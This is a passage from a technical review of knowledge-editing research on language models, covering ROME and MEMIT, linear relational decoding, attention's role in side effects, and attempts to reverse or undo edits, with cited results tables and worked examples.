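The example with two coordinates gives each relation its own direction. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested how separate the maps are by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. In the original set of 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation. In a larger set of 79, which they built to contain overlaps, groups of maps were interchangeable. A map for the gender associated with an occupation worked about as well on university degrees, and many relations that end in a country could also share a map. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than specific relations. However, they trained these maps to predict correct objects, so the result shows that one map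 can serve several relations, but not that the model uses a single computation for them.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found overlap between two relations that matter for the Spain example, a country's capital and its largest city. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and fitted a map for each relation on the model OLMo-3-7B. The map for capitals got 12 of the 22 right. It still got 12 right when they replaced its subject term, W_r s, with the one from the map for largest cities and kept its constant, b_r. The constant alone got none right. The reverse swap did more harm, reducing correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

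This is modest evidence because it covers only 22 countries, but it suggests that the two relations read much the same part of the vector and differ mostly in the constant. If so, an edit that makes the model name Hartford as the capital of Spain would probably also make it more likely to name Hartford as Spain's largest city.

A constant can select an answer if the model works by adding up support for each candidate. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head (one of the separate units that make up attention in each layer) raised the score of each possible answer, and from which words. Some heads draw almost entirely on the subject and extract the same attributes whatever the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball".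 Other heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, almost regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of answers of the right type. The correct answer scores highest because it gets support from both the subject and the relation.

This gives a simple way that editing one fact about a subject can also change the model's answers about its other relations. The example below uses invented numbers for a question about Spain's official language.

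| Token | Support from "Spain" | Support from "official language" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| French | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Madrid | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hartford, after a moderate edit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hartford, after a strong edit | 8 | 0 | 8 |

On the question about the capital, the relation adds its 4 points to cities, so even after the moderate edit Hartford beats Madrid by 9 to 7. The strong edit also makes Hartford the answer to the language question. ROME's search pushes the new object well past the point where it overtakes the old one, so its edits may often be strong enough to change answers about other relations. That would fit the leakage that Ye and colleagues measured, but it is an extrapolation because Chughtai and colleagues studied only unedited models.

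Heads that ignore the question are also only part of the mechanism. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) found in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that changing the relation changes which heads read from the subject. Cutting the subject's contribution through the most relation-sensitive heads also changed correct answers. The relation therefore partly controls what attention extracts, so a well-aimed edit might affect only one relation.

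### The subject's vector is not a fixed record

Niwa and colleagues mainly studied facts that change over time. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. When they copied the vector at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, support for the first year's answer rose and support for the second year's fell. Other valid answers for the same subject barely moved. So enrichment had loaded Ronaldo's clubs and had already begun to favor one of them based on the year, which came before his name in the prompt.

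This choice depended on the subject as well as the year. A general "year" shift estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

The models also used the year through a route that bypassed the subject. Attention at the end of the prompt read the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turned it into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes were additive, and the models used both for most questions. An edit at the subject's last token acts directly on only one of them. These results cover English prompts that begin with a year, and facts that the model already knew for at least two different years, so they may not describe recall in general.

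Researchers also disagree about how much the MLPs contribute to enrichment. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated earlier tests on 17 models. Early MLPs at the last subject token mattered most in the GPT models and most of the LLaMA models, as expected. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs had an unusually large effect, and blocking those outputs removed many of the subject's attributes.

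A third test gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting off the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced recall by 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the equivalent MLP layers. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. Even so, the evidence that attention plays an added role in Qwen is better than the evidence that MLPs matter less there. MEMIT changes only MLPs, and all of Park and Jo's successful MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B carried over to aliases.

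### How many layers one attribute needs

The phrase "early and middle layers" covers a lot of ground. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the model needs for one attribute. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The method has four steps:

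1. **Lock the vectors.** Take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into every later layer, so that no later layer can develop them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks where the computation ends.
2. **Run a contrasting prompt.** Replace Merkel with Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and save the vectors at that name.
3. **Isolate a set of layers.** Pass Merkel's vectors through the chosen layers only, feeding the output of each into the next. Put Gates's vectors into all the layers in between. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers.
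4. **Search.** Starting from Merkel's raw token vectors, jump as many layers ahead as possible without losing the answer, and repeat until the end point.

They call the result a minimal path. To find an alternative path, they repeated the search without the end point from the first step, so the path could continue into deeper layers. The table gives results for 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. The raw token vectors count as one step in the path lengths.

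| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Retrieving an attribute usually takes several layers. The "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of the paths skip no layers. The alternative paths show that deeper layers can retrieve the attribute when an experimenter forces them to, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses those layers in an ordinary run. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the procedure. When the skipped layers received a repeat of Merkel's latest vectors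 in place of Gates's, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper, while the main paths hardly changed.

In another test, they supplied the finished vectors to all the layers after the end point and Gates's vectors to all the layers before it. LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. So the right answer often also depends on what the rest of the prompt reads from the name at lower layers. A weight edit can't change anything below the layer it modifies, so some of what other positions read about Spain will stay the same.

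### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit it

If a fact depends on particular layers, those should be the best layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method behind ROME, to measure how much the MLPs around each layer contributed. They then edited the fact with ROME at different layers and measured how much the probability of the new object rose.

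The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The edits' high success rate doesn't seem to explain why causal tracing failed to predict edit success. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts, but Hase and colleagues got the same result with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and with other editing methods. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, tracing explained at most an extra 3% of the variation in edit success.

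Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Hochman and colleagues instead propose that the model needs several successive changes to the entity's vector, so an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, wherever the knowledge is stored.

This second explanation is plausible for early edits, but Hochman and colleagues didn't test it by editing a model. It fits late edits less well. In LLaMA, the main path ends around layer 5 on average, yet ROME worked at layer 21 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The models differ, but an edit that late is unlikely to interrupt the loading of the old attribute. It more likely adds the new object to a finished vector before attention reads it, which is closer to overriding.

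### What the narrow-mapping account needs from this picture

Most of the dispute over layers doesn't affect the narrow-mapping account, which can hold whether Spain's attributes load over five layers or ten, and whether MLPs load them alone or with attention. But the account requires the vector at "Spain" to carry attributes that several relations use, and this is its best-supported part. Experiments that block attention, replace vectors or fit linear maps all support it, in several families of models.

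The account also requires W_rΔ to be small for relations other than the edited one, but the evidence on this point is much less favourable. Related questions seem to share parts of the vector, and some heads extract the same attributes regardless of the question. An edit strong enough to replace Madrid could easily affect other answers about Spain. We can't tell from unedited models how often this happens, because it depends on the shift a real edit produces.

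Findings about attention heads give some support to the idea that reasoning chains use other stores of the old fact. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. ROME and MEMIT do not change those weights. The alternative paths in deeper layers could be a second store, but only if the model uses them without an experimenter's intervention.

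## Does the edit leave the subject's representation unchanged?

The second claim of the narrow-mapping account is that an edit to Spain's capital leaves the model's representation of Spain otherwise unchanged. "Unchanged" could mean at least three things here:

1. The vector at "Spain" is the same as before the edit.
2. The vector is different, but later layers still read the same language, currency and continent from it.
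3. The attributes that depend on the capital, such as the city where other countries keep their embassies, still fit Madrid.

After the edit, Spain's language and currency should stay the same, but the embassies should move to Hartford. Leaving an attribute unchanged is therefore sometimes a success and sometimes a failure, and it isn't always clear which. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. His gender should stay the same, but the model could reasonably move his birthplace to Canada too.

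The edit does change the subject's vector, and ROME and MEMIT edits often change answers about unrelated attributes as well. The surface-recall account is better supported for dependent attributes, which the edit doesn't update to match the new fact.

### The vector changes wherever the name appears

The weight update is enough to show that the edit changes the subject's representation. When the key at "Spain" closely matches the key used for the edit, the edited MLP adds nearly the full shift to the vector there, whatever relation follows the name. The vector stays the same below the edited layer, but every later layer works from the altered version.

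The shift is also large. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME amplifies the signal at the edited layer 35-fold in GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT makes smaller changes in each layer it edits. Yan and colleagues found that the value vectors ROME writes into LLaMA-2 7B are much longer than the ones they replace.

Making many edits also changes the vectors of unedited entities. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compared LLaMA3-8B's residual stream on ordinary news text before and after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The biggest changes were generally at the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner".

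To find out why, they split each key into a part that is similar for most entities, which might encode that the entity is a proper noun, and a part that differs between entities. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the shared part accounted for 68% of the squared size of MEMIT's change, compared with 28% on the edit prompts. A thousand edits to other subjects could therefore slightly change the vector at "Spain" because "Spain" is a name.

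### Answers about unrelated attributes

A changed vector does no harm if the model still answers correctly about Spain's language and currency. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half about popular entities on Wikipedia. They edited one fact at a time and then asked about a different relation of the same subject. They used GPT-4 to remove relations that the edit might reasonably affect. The model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a question about the tower's color should make the correct color more probable than "New York".

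The table shows the percentage of questions each model passed. The last column is for a version of ROME that limits attention to the edited subject.

| Model | Before editing | After ROME | After ROME with limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| Llama3 (8B) | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama2 (13B) | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 |

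After the edit, GPT-J assigned an average probability of 48.4% to the new object on these questions and 3.3% to the correct answer. The correct answer's probability was already low before the edit, averaging 8.8%.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found less damage, though still a lot. They counted the unedited model's top prediction as the correct answer, so every model scored 100 before editing. After ROME edits, the scores were 41.1 for GPT2-XL, 48.5 for GPT-J and 53.6 for Llama-2. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 48.5 and 11.9 for GPT-J, because an answer that starts as the model's top prediction has further to fall.

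Both tests can also miss errors. Liu and colleagues describe an edit to GPT2-XL that makes Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese. When asked which club he plays for, the edited model answered Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The model would still pass as long as "FC Barcelona" remained more probable than "Chinese".

A fact can be changed with less harm than this. In the same experiment, fine-tuning GPT-J changed the edited fact almost as reliably as ROME (99.6% against 99.9%) and scored 89.1 on other relations, but it succeeded on only 47.4% of paraphrases, compared with ROME's 99.0%. Liu and colleagues also edited an MLP at the last word of the relation, which doesn't change the subject's vector. GPT-J then scored 83.3 on other relations and 74.2% on paraphrases.

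Wang and colleagues conclude from this kind of trade-off that a model can score well on the edited fact and its paraphrases by recognising the subject and producing the new object, whatever the relation. A model that answered "Hartford" to every question about Spain would get full marks on both tests. Some of what these benchmarks count as surface recall may therefore be only an association between the subject and the new object, rather than recall of a fact.

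### Lost or drowned out?

A wrong answer about Spain's language doesn't prove that the vector has lost the information, because the vector can still encode "Spanish" while the edit promotes "Hartford" more strongly.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on attention in GPT-J suggest that this happens often. They first copied internal outputs from the edited model into the unedited one to find which ones caused the harm. The prompts stated the edited fact and then asked about another subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from six neighbouring layers lowered it by up to 4.59 points, with the strongest effect near the edited layer. Copying attention outputs from six middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points.

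They then went the other way and gave the edited model the unedited model's attention weights, which set how strongly each position reads from the others. The subject's vector still contained the edit, but in ten consecutive layers attention read it only as strongly as before. This cut the new object's probability by 54.0% on one type of question and 89.6% on the other. (The two types were questions like the one about the Louvre and questions about the subject's other relations.)

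Much of the damage therefore depends on attention reading too heavily from the edited subject. This fits the idea that the other attributes are still in the vector but the new object outweighs them. It doesn't prove it, because making "New York" less probable doesn't necessarily restore the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that the right answer became up to 739% more probable, but that figure is hard to interpret because such a large rise would put the answer far above its probability before the edit.

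The change in attention weights is a better guide to the damage than how far the vector moves. On questions about the subject's other relations, the new object's probability had a correlation of 0.62 with the change in attention weights and 0.31 with the distance between the old and new vectors.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed the same kind of change in a single attention head. They removed connections inside a model one at a time, keeping only those needed for a given answer. The remaining connections form a small network, or circuit, for each fact. They compared the circuits before and after a ROME edit whose new object was "Intel". Before the edit, one head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and passed on "controller". After the edit, the same head extracted "Intel" from the subject's position, and "Intel" became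 the model's top prediction by that layer.

The head's weights were unchanged, so its output changed because the vector it reads had changed. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server, so the new signal affected at least one question about a different subject.

Attention can't be the whole explanation. The version of ROME in the last column of the table adds a penalty for heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The penalty raised every model's score, but none rose above about 60% of its original score. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure some of what the model knows about the subject.

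### Edits to one subject interfere with each other

Another way to test whether the shift from editing one relation affects what the model reads for another is to edit two facts about the same subject, such as Spain's capital and then its currency. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark for such cases with 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 facts per subject compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on three models and repeated each test 30 times with different facts.

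ROME, MEMIT and PMET all did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to drop. In a related test of MEMIT on GPT-J, making up to three edits per subject lowered the success of those edits, but not the scores for neighbouring subjects or the model's general ability to predict text.

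When edits are made in one batch, similar keys are enough to explain the interference. Sequential edits also provide evidence about the values. For the second edit, MEMIT starts from a vector that already contains the first and searches for a further shift to add. If that shift didn't affect what the model extracts from the vector for the first relation, both edits would survive, but in Duan and colleagues' experiments the first edit was often lost.

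This is indirect evidence about facts the model learned in training, which might be harder to disrupt than a newly inserted fact. For instance, if several layers contribute to "Spanish", a shift at one site may be less likely to displace it.

The vector can hold several new facts at once, as Dong and colleagues' joint edits to John Smith showed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pursued the same goal differently in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. They trained a small network to split the subject's vector into one part for the relation they wanted to edit and another for everything else. During training, they replaced the whole vector with each part in turn and checked whether the model could still produce the matching facts.

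Their edit then changes only the part for the edited relation, and the weight update includes a penalty for disturbing the rest. They report that this preserves other facts about the subject much better than existing methods, with similar success on the edit itself. So editing at the subject's position does not have to cause this damage. ROME and MEMIT cause it because their search hardly restricts what else the shift may change.

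### What the added vector contains

Park, Kim and Jo looked at the shift itself. For each fact, they searched for two directions in the residual stream, w₁ for the new object and w₂ for the old one, such that swapping the vector's components along them would change the answer. If h is the subject's vector, their edit adds

δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

Their example changes the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h has a component of 1 along the Apple direction w₁ and 5 along the Google direction w₂. The edit adds 4w₁ − 4w₂, so if the directions are perpendicular, the components become 5 and 1.

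They then took the shift that the usual search produces, which is free to use any direction, and measured how much of it lay in the plane of w₁ and w₂. These are averages for 1,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B:

| | Part in the plane | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift's squared length | 24.2% | 75.8% |
| Probability of the new object when added alone | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The usual shift is unexpectedly concentrated. A random vector in LLaMA3-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have only about 0.05% of its squared length in any given plane.

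Park, Kim and Jo conclude that the rest of the shift contains directions that are less essential. That may be true, but these directions are still relevant to the edited fact, because on their own they raise the new object to nearly the same probability. The usual search pushes towards the new object along far more directions than it needs, and each extra direction is another chance to overlap with something the model reads for a different relation.

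Restricting the shift seems to reduce side effects. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, their method scored 74.2 for preserving other facts in LLaMA3-8B, compared with 28.2 for MEMIT. But those facts were about other subjects, and the method also removes the shared part of each key, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a narrower shift would preserve the fact about Spain's language.

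### The experiment that would settle it

A more direct test would decode Spain's language and currency from the vector at "Spain" before and after the edit. No published study seems to do this. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) comes close. It finds that hidden states for edited and unedited facts are hard to tell apart before editing, but easier after ROME edits and, to a lesser extent, MEMIT edits. However, it uses the vector at the end of the prompt and tests only whether a fact has been edited. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) decodes the old and new objects from attention heads in edited models, but not the subject's other attributes.

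The linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to unedited models would suit this experiment well. It could go as follows:

1. Fit a map for each of several relations on the unedited model, using the vector at the last subject token a few layers above the planned edit. Include an unrelated relation (official language), one that overlaps with the edit (largest city) and one that depends on it (where the embassies are).
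2. Edit one country's capital and record the change in its vector, Δ.
3. Apply the original maps to the new vector. The output for relation r changes by W_rΔ, which may or may not be enough to overturn the lead that "Spanish" had over other languages.
4. Undo the edit, repeat the procedure for many other countries, and fit new maps to the edited vectors. Test each map on countries that played no part in fitting it.
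5. Repeat the test with random shifts of the same length, to separate the effect of the edit's direction from the effect of its size.

Comparing the maps with the model's own answers would separate explanations that the current benchmarks run together.

| Original map gives "Spanish" | New map gives "Spanish" | Model gives "Spanish" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The edit left the attribute alone |
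| Yes | Yes | No | The attribute is intact, but the new object drowns it out |
| No | Yes | No | The information survives in a form that the model no longer uses |
| No | No | No | The edit removed the attribute, or no linear map can find it |

The attention experiments suggest that many failures would fall in the second row, but the incomplete recovery when attention is limited suggests that some would fall lower down. ROME and MEMIT edits often change the answers to unrelated questions, but until someone runs the test, we won't know whether the information behind those answers has also changed.

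### Dependent attributes are not rebuilt

Yao, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an edit carries over to attributes that should follow from it. They changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked the model for the official currency and the capital of his home country. The unedited model had answered both questions correctly, but the edited model answered "China" to both.

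Those answers fit neither an unchanged representation of Mugler, which would have given the French currency and Paris, nor a proper update, which would have given the Chinese currency and Beijing. After the edit, an attention head that used to extract the final answer extracted "China" instead. The unedited model could also answer without the words about his home country, so it may have read French attributes directly from Mugler's vector, without a separate step through France. The edit added "China" to that vector, but nothing in ROME's objective would add the Chinese currency or Beijing.

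These are two worked examples with no success rates, but they fit Cohen and colleagues' finding that the model gives the original answer in only about a quarter of failures. If the new object often blocks the old attribute without supplying the right one, most wrong answers should be something other than the original answer.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied dependent facts in an artificial world where they knew exactly what should follow from each edit. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three separate circular orders and trained a two-layer transformer on facts about which entity comes one to four places before or after another. If an edit gives an entity a new neighbor in one circle, its other relations in that circle should change to match, while the other two circles should stay the same.

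Before any edits, the model recalled 94% to 99% of facts in each circle. It did about as well on relations it had to infer, such as working out who comes before an entity from who comes after it. Its internal vectors also formed rings that matched the circular orders.

ROME edits damaged this structure. Even when an edit corrected a mistake, accuracy on direct questions fell by about 22 points on average, both in the edited circle and in the other two. Accuracy on inferred relations fell by about as much, and accuracy on two-step questions fell by 30 to 32 points.

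Nishi and colleagues measured the damage to the vectors by listing the distances between all pairs of entities and dividing the size of the change in this list by its original size, so a score of 0 means no change. When an edit moved the answer one place around the circle, the average score was 1.8. When it moved the answer four places, the score was about 28 for all three circles. The edits broke the rings rather than moving an entity to a new place in an orderly ring.

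A single edit doesn't damage a large language model this badly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ROME only lowered GPT-J's score on neighbouring subjects from 82.4 to 80.3. Nishi and colleagues did see milder damage of this kind in Llama 3 8B, where the months of the year also form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to the order of the months, and the ring became more distorted as the edits moved the answers further from the truth. The toy model is most useful for showing that an editor can insert a fact into a well-organised representation without reorganising anything around it.

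Editing Messi's native language to Chinese also changed his club to Shanghai Shenhua, apparently because the edit moved his vector towards things associated with China in general. This looks like an exception, because a related attribute changed to match the edit. A native speaker of Chinese is more likely to play for a Chinese club than a native speaker of Spanish is. But speaking Chinese doesn't imply playing in Shanghai, and the club was meant to be a test of an unrelated fact. Changes that spread by association will reach some facts that depend on the edit and some that don't.

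Later layers can produce a sensible consequence of an edit to a vector if the edit is designed for that. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023), an edit to the vector at "John" adds the attribute "plays the oboe", and the model then completes "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". The method learns such edits from examples in which the consequence is the target, whereas ROME's target is only the new object on the edit prompt.

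The second claim therefore needs rewording. An edit adds a strong signal for one object to the subject's vector, and this signal often affects the model's answers about other relations, but the edit doesn't update the subject's other attributes to match. This also helps explain why the model gets "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" wrong even though the prompt names Spain. The vector at "Spain" now points strongly to Hartford, but the edit added nothing there about Hartford's mayor. If the model behaves as it did with Mugler, it will answer "Hartford".

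## Is the old fact overwritten or outcompeted?

ROME and MEMIT leave most of a model's weights unchanged, including those in every attention head, so any support for the old answer, "Madrid", that comes from those weights could survive the edit. Some researchers therefore think that an edit adds a signal for the new fact that is strong enough to suppress the old one without replacing it. If so, an edited model might fail on reasoning chains because the old fact returns wherever the new signal is too weak to suppress it.

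Suppose the support for each answer is the sum of contributions from different parts of the model. In this invented example, the layer that ROME will change gives "Madrid" 3 points before the edit, and the rest of the model gives it 4. At least three kinds of edit would make the model answer "Hartford".

| | Madrid, from the edited layer | Madrid, from the rest of the model | Hartford |
|---|---|---|---|
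| No edit | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Overwriting | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Outcompeting | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Suppressing | 3 | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, the weights in the rest of the model are unchanged, but they contribute less because the new signal changes the input to later layers. ROME's search could produce any of these edits because it rewards a high probability for "Hartford" and has no separate term for Madrid.

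### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues make the most detailed case for suppression in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They asked whether edits to unrelated facts depend on the same weights. To find out, they trained a mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. A one keeps the edited weight as it is, and a zero sets it to zero. For ROME, the training went as follows:

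1. Edit 3,000 CounterFact facts, starting from the original model each time, and save the 3,000 edited matrices.
2. For each fact, put its matrix into the model, apply the shared mask and run the edit prompt.
3. Keep all the weights frozen and adjust only the mask. The training penalises a mask if the old object isn't at least 20 times as probable as the new one, or if the mask zeroes more than 10% of the matrix. It also pushes the model's output towards that of the unedited model.
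4. Entries can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. At the end, a threshold turns each one into a 0 or a 1.

The MEMIT experiment used one batch of 1,000 edited facts and a mask trained only for the last edited layer. The masks were then tested on facts not used in training, with 1,700 separate ROME edits and a new batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits.

| Editor | Model | Weights zeroed in the layer | Old object beats new one | Same top answer as the unedited model |
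|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models ranked the old object above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations absent from training, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 without severely damaging either model. ROME edits had made GPT-2 XL much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and the mask repaired more than half of that damage.

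### What the mask removes

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each MLP and each attention block adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer normally adds 0.13 to the score of the original answer. After a ROME edit, it adds 4.55 to the score of the new one, 35 times as much. Attention in later layers also adds far more than usual. The mask removes the increase at the edited layer and most of attention's extra contribution.

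LLaMA-3.2 has a smaller rise at the edited layer and a larger one in attention at layers 19 to 21, which the mask also removes. These results fit the earlier evidence that attention reads too heavily from an edited subject. A large signal could also suppress the old fact more directly, because transformer layers rescale each vector before reading it, and a very large addition makes the rest of the vector smaller relative to it.

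The decomposition gives weaker evidence about what happens to the old fact. Holmov and colleagues conclude that later MLPs keep processing it because they contribute similar amounts to original and edited answers. But an MLP could add similar amounts to "Madrid" before the edit and to "Hartford" after it without retaining anything about Madrid. The LLaMA-3.2 measurement may also have followed a token that the model rarely produces, since the new object's average probability after an edit was only about 0.0002, far below the target of ROME's search.

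It is also unclear how the mask works. Most of the weights it zeroes aren't the ones that ROME changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the average change to the weights the mask zeroes was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. In a separate test without any training, Holmov and colleagues found that setting the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. The mask therefore seems to disable parts of the layer that strong edits need, rather than undo the edit. The weights it zeroes are concentrated in a few output dimensions, one of which loses 74.6% of its weights.

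Edits could share these weights for reasons unrelated to suppression. Park, Kim and Jo found that keys for different entities have a large part in common. A mask that blocks the layer's response to this common part might therefore weaken many edits at once. Holmov and colleagues don't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would have been a useful comparison.

Their last test applied the GPT-2 XL mask while ROME was making the edit. If other weights could do the same job, ROME should have used them instead, but its success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. This is good evidence that ROME relies heavily on the masked weights, though they aren't strictly necessary, since 38% of edits succeeded without them. The test also doesn't measure the old fact. Under any account of editing, more edits should fail when a tenth of the layer, chosen for its importance to edits, is masked.

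### What reversal can and cannot show

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to W. Subtracting that matrix restores W exactly, and since no other weight has changed, the model returns to its old answer. The same would hold for all three edits in the invented example, including the one that overwrites the layer's output. Reversal shows that the information needed for "Madrid" is still somewhere in the weights, but not where it is or whether it has any effect while the edit is in place.

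Reversing an edit without a copy of W is harder. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, managed it without any training. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts in order of size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

They reasoned that a strong edit should dominate the largest parts, so they deleted the few largest and kept the rest. The table gives results for 310 single ROME edits per model.

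| Model | Cosine similarity between the largest part and the edit | Original answer restored, one part deleted | Original answer restored, best result with up to 15 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.20 | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Below 0.77 | 31.9% | 62.9% |

In GPT2-XL, the edit is so large that it is nearly identical to the matrix's largest component. In the newer models, the edit is mixed with several components. Deleting components removed new answers more reliably than it restored old ones. At GPT-J's best setting, the model still gave the new object in only 2.3% of cases, but it failed to give the original answer in 20%. The deleted components probably also contributed to the layer's ordinary computation.

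Edits are also more separable than the phrase "one mask" might suggest. They may share a route to the output, but each also has content of its own that researchers can remove separately. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse chosen edits and keep the others. They trained gates that shrink individual entries inside the largest parts instead of deleting those parts whole. In one set of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model's outputs stayed the same for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with 21% when they deleted the largest parts.

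*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survived later fine-tuning less well than facts from the original training, and that they lasted longer when the fine-tuning avoided the edited layer. Retention of the original facts depended less on which layers the fine-tuning changed. The paper's hypothesis is that an edit sits mostly in one layer while original knowledge is spread over many. If it is right, most of what the model knew about Madrid as Spain's capital survives outside the layer that ROME edits.

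Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts, but they report no results on reasoning chains or other questions that depend on the edited fact. Their explanation also fits poorly with Cohen and colleagues' finding that only about a quarter of wrong answers are the original ones.

### Text that brings the old answer back

An edited model that returns to the old fact without any change to its weights would be a better sign that the fact is still active. Xie, Cao and colleagues report many such cases in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They put one of three kinds of text before the question. For the Spain edit, these would be a short Wikipedia summary of Madrid, the word "Madrid" repeated several times, or the question "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?"

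The table shows how often edited versions of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer to CounterFact questions. AlphaEdit is a newer locate-then-edit method that changes weights only in directions that should not disturb other facts.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
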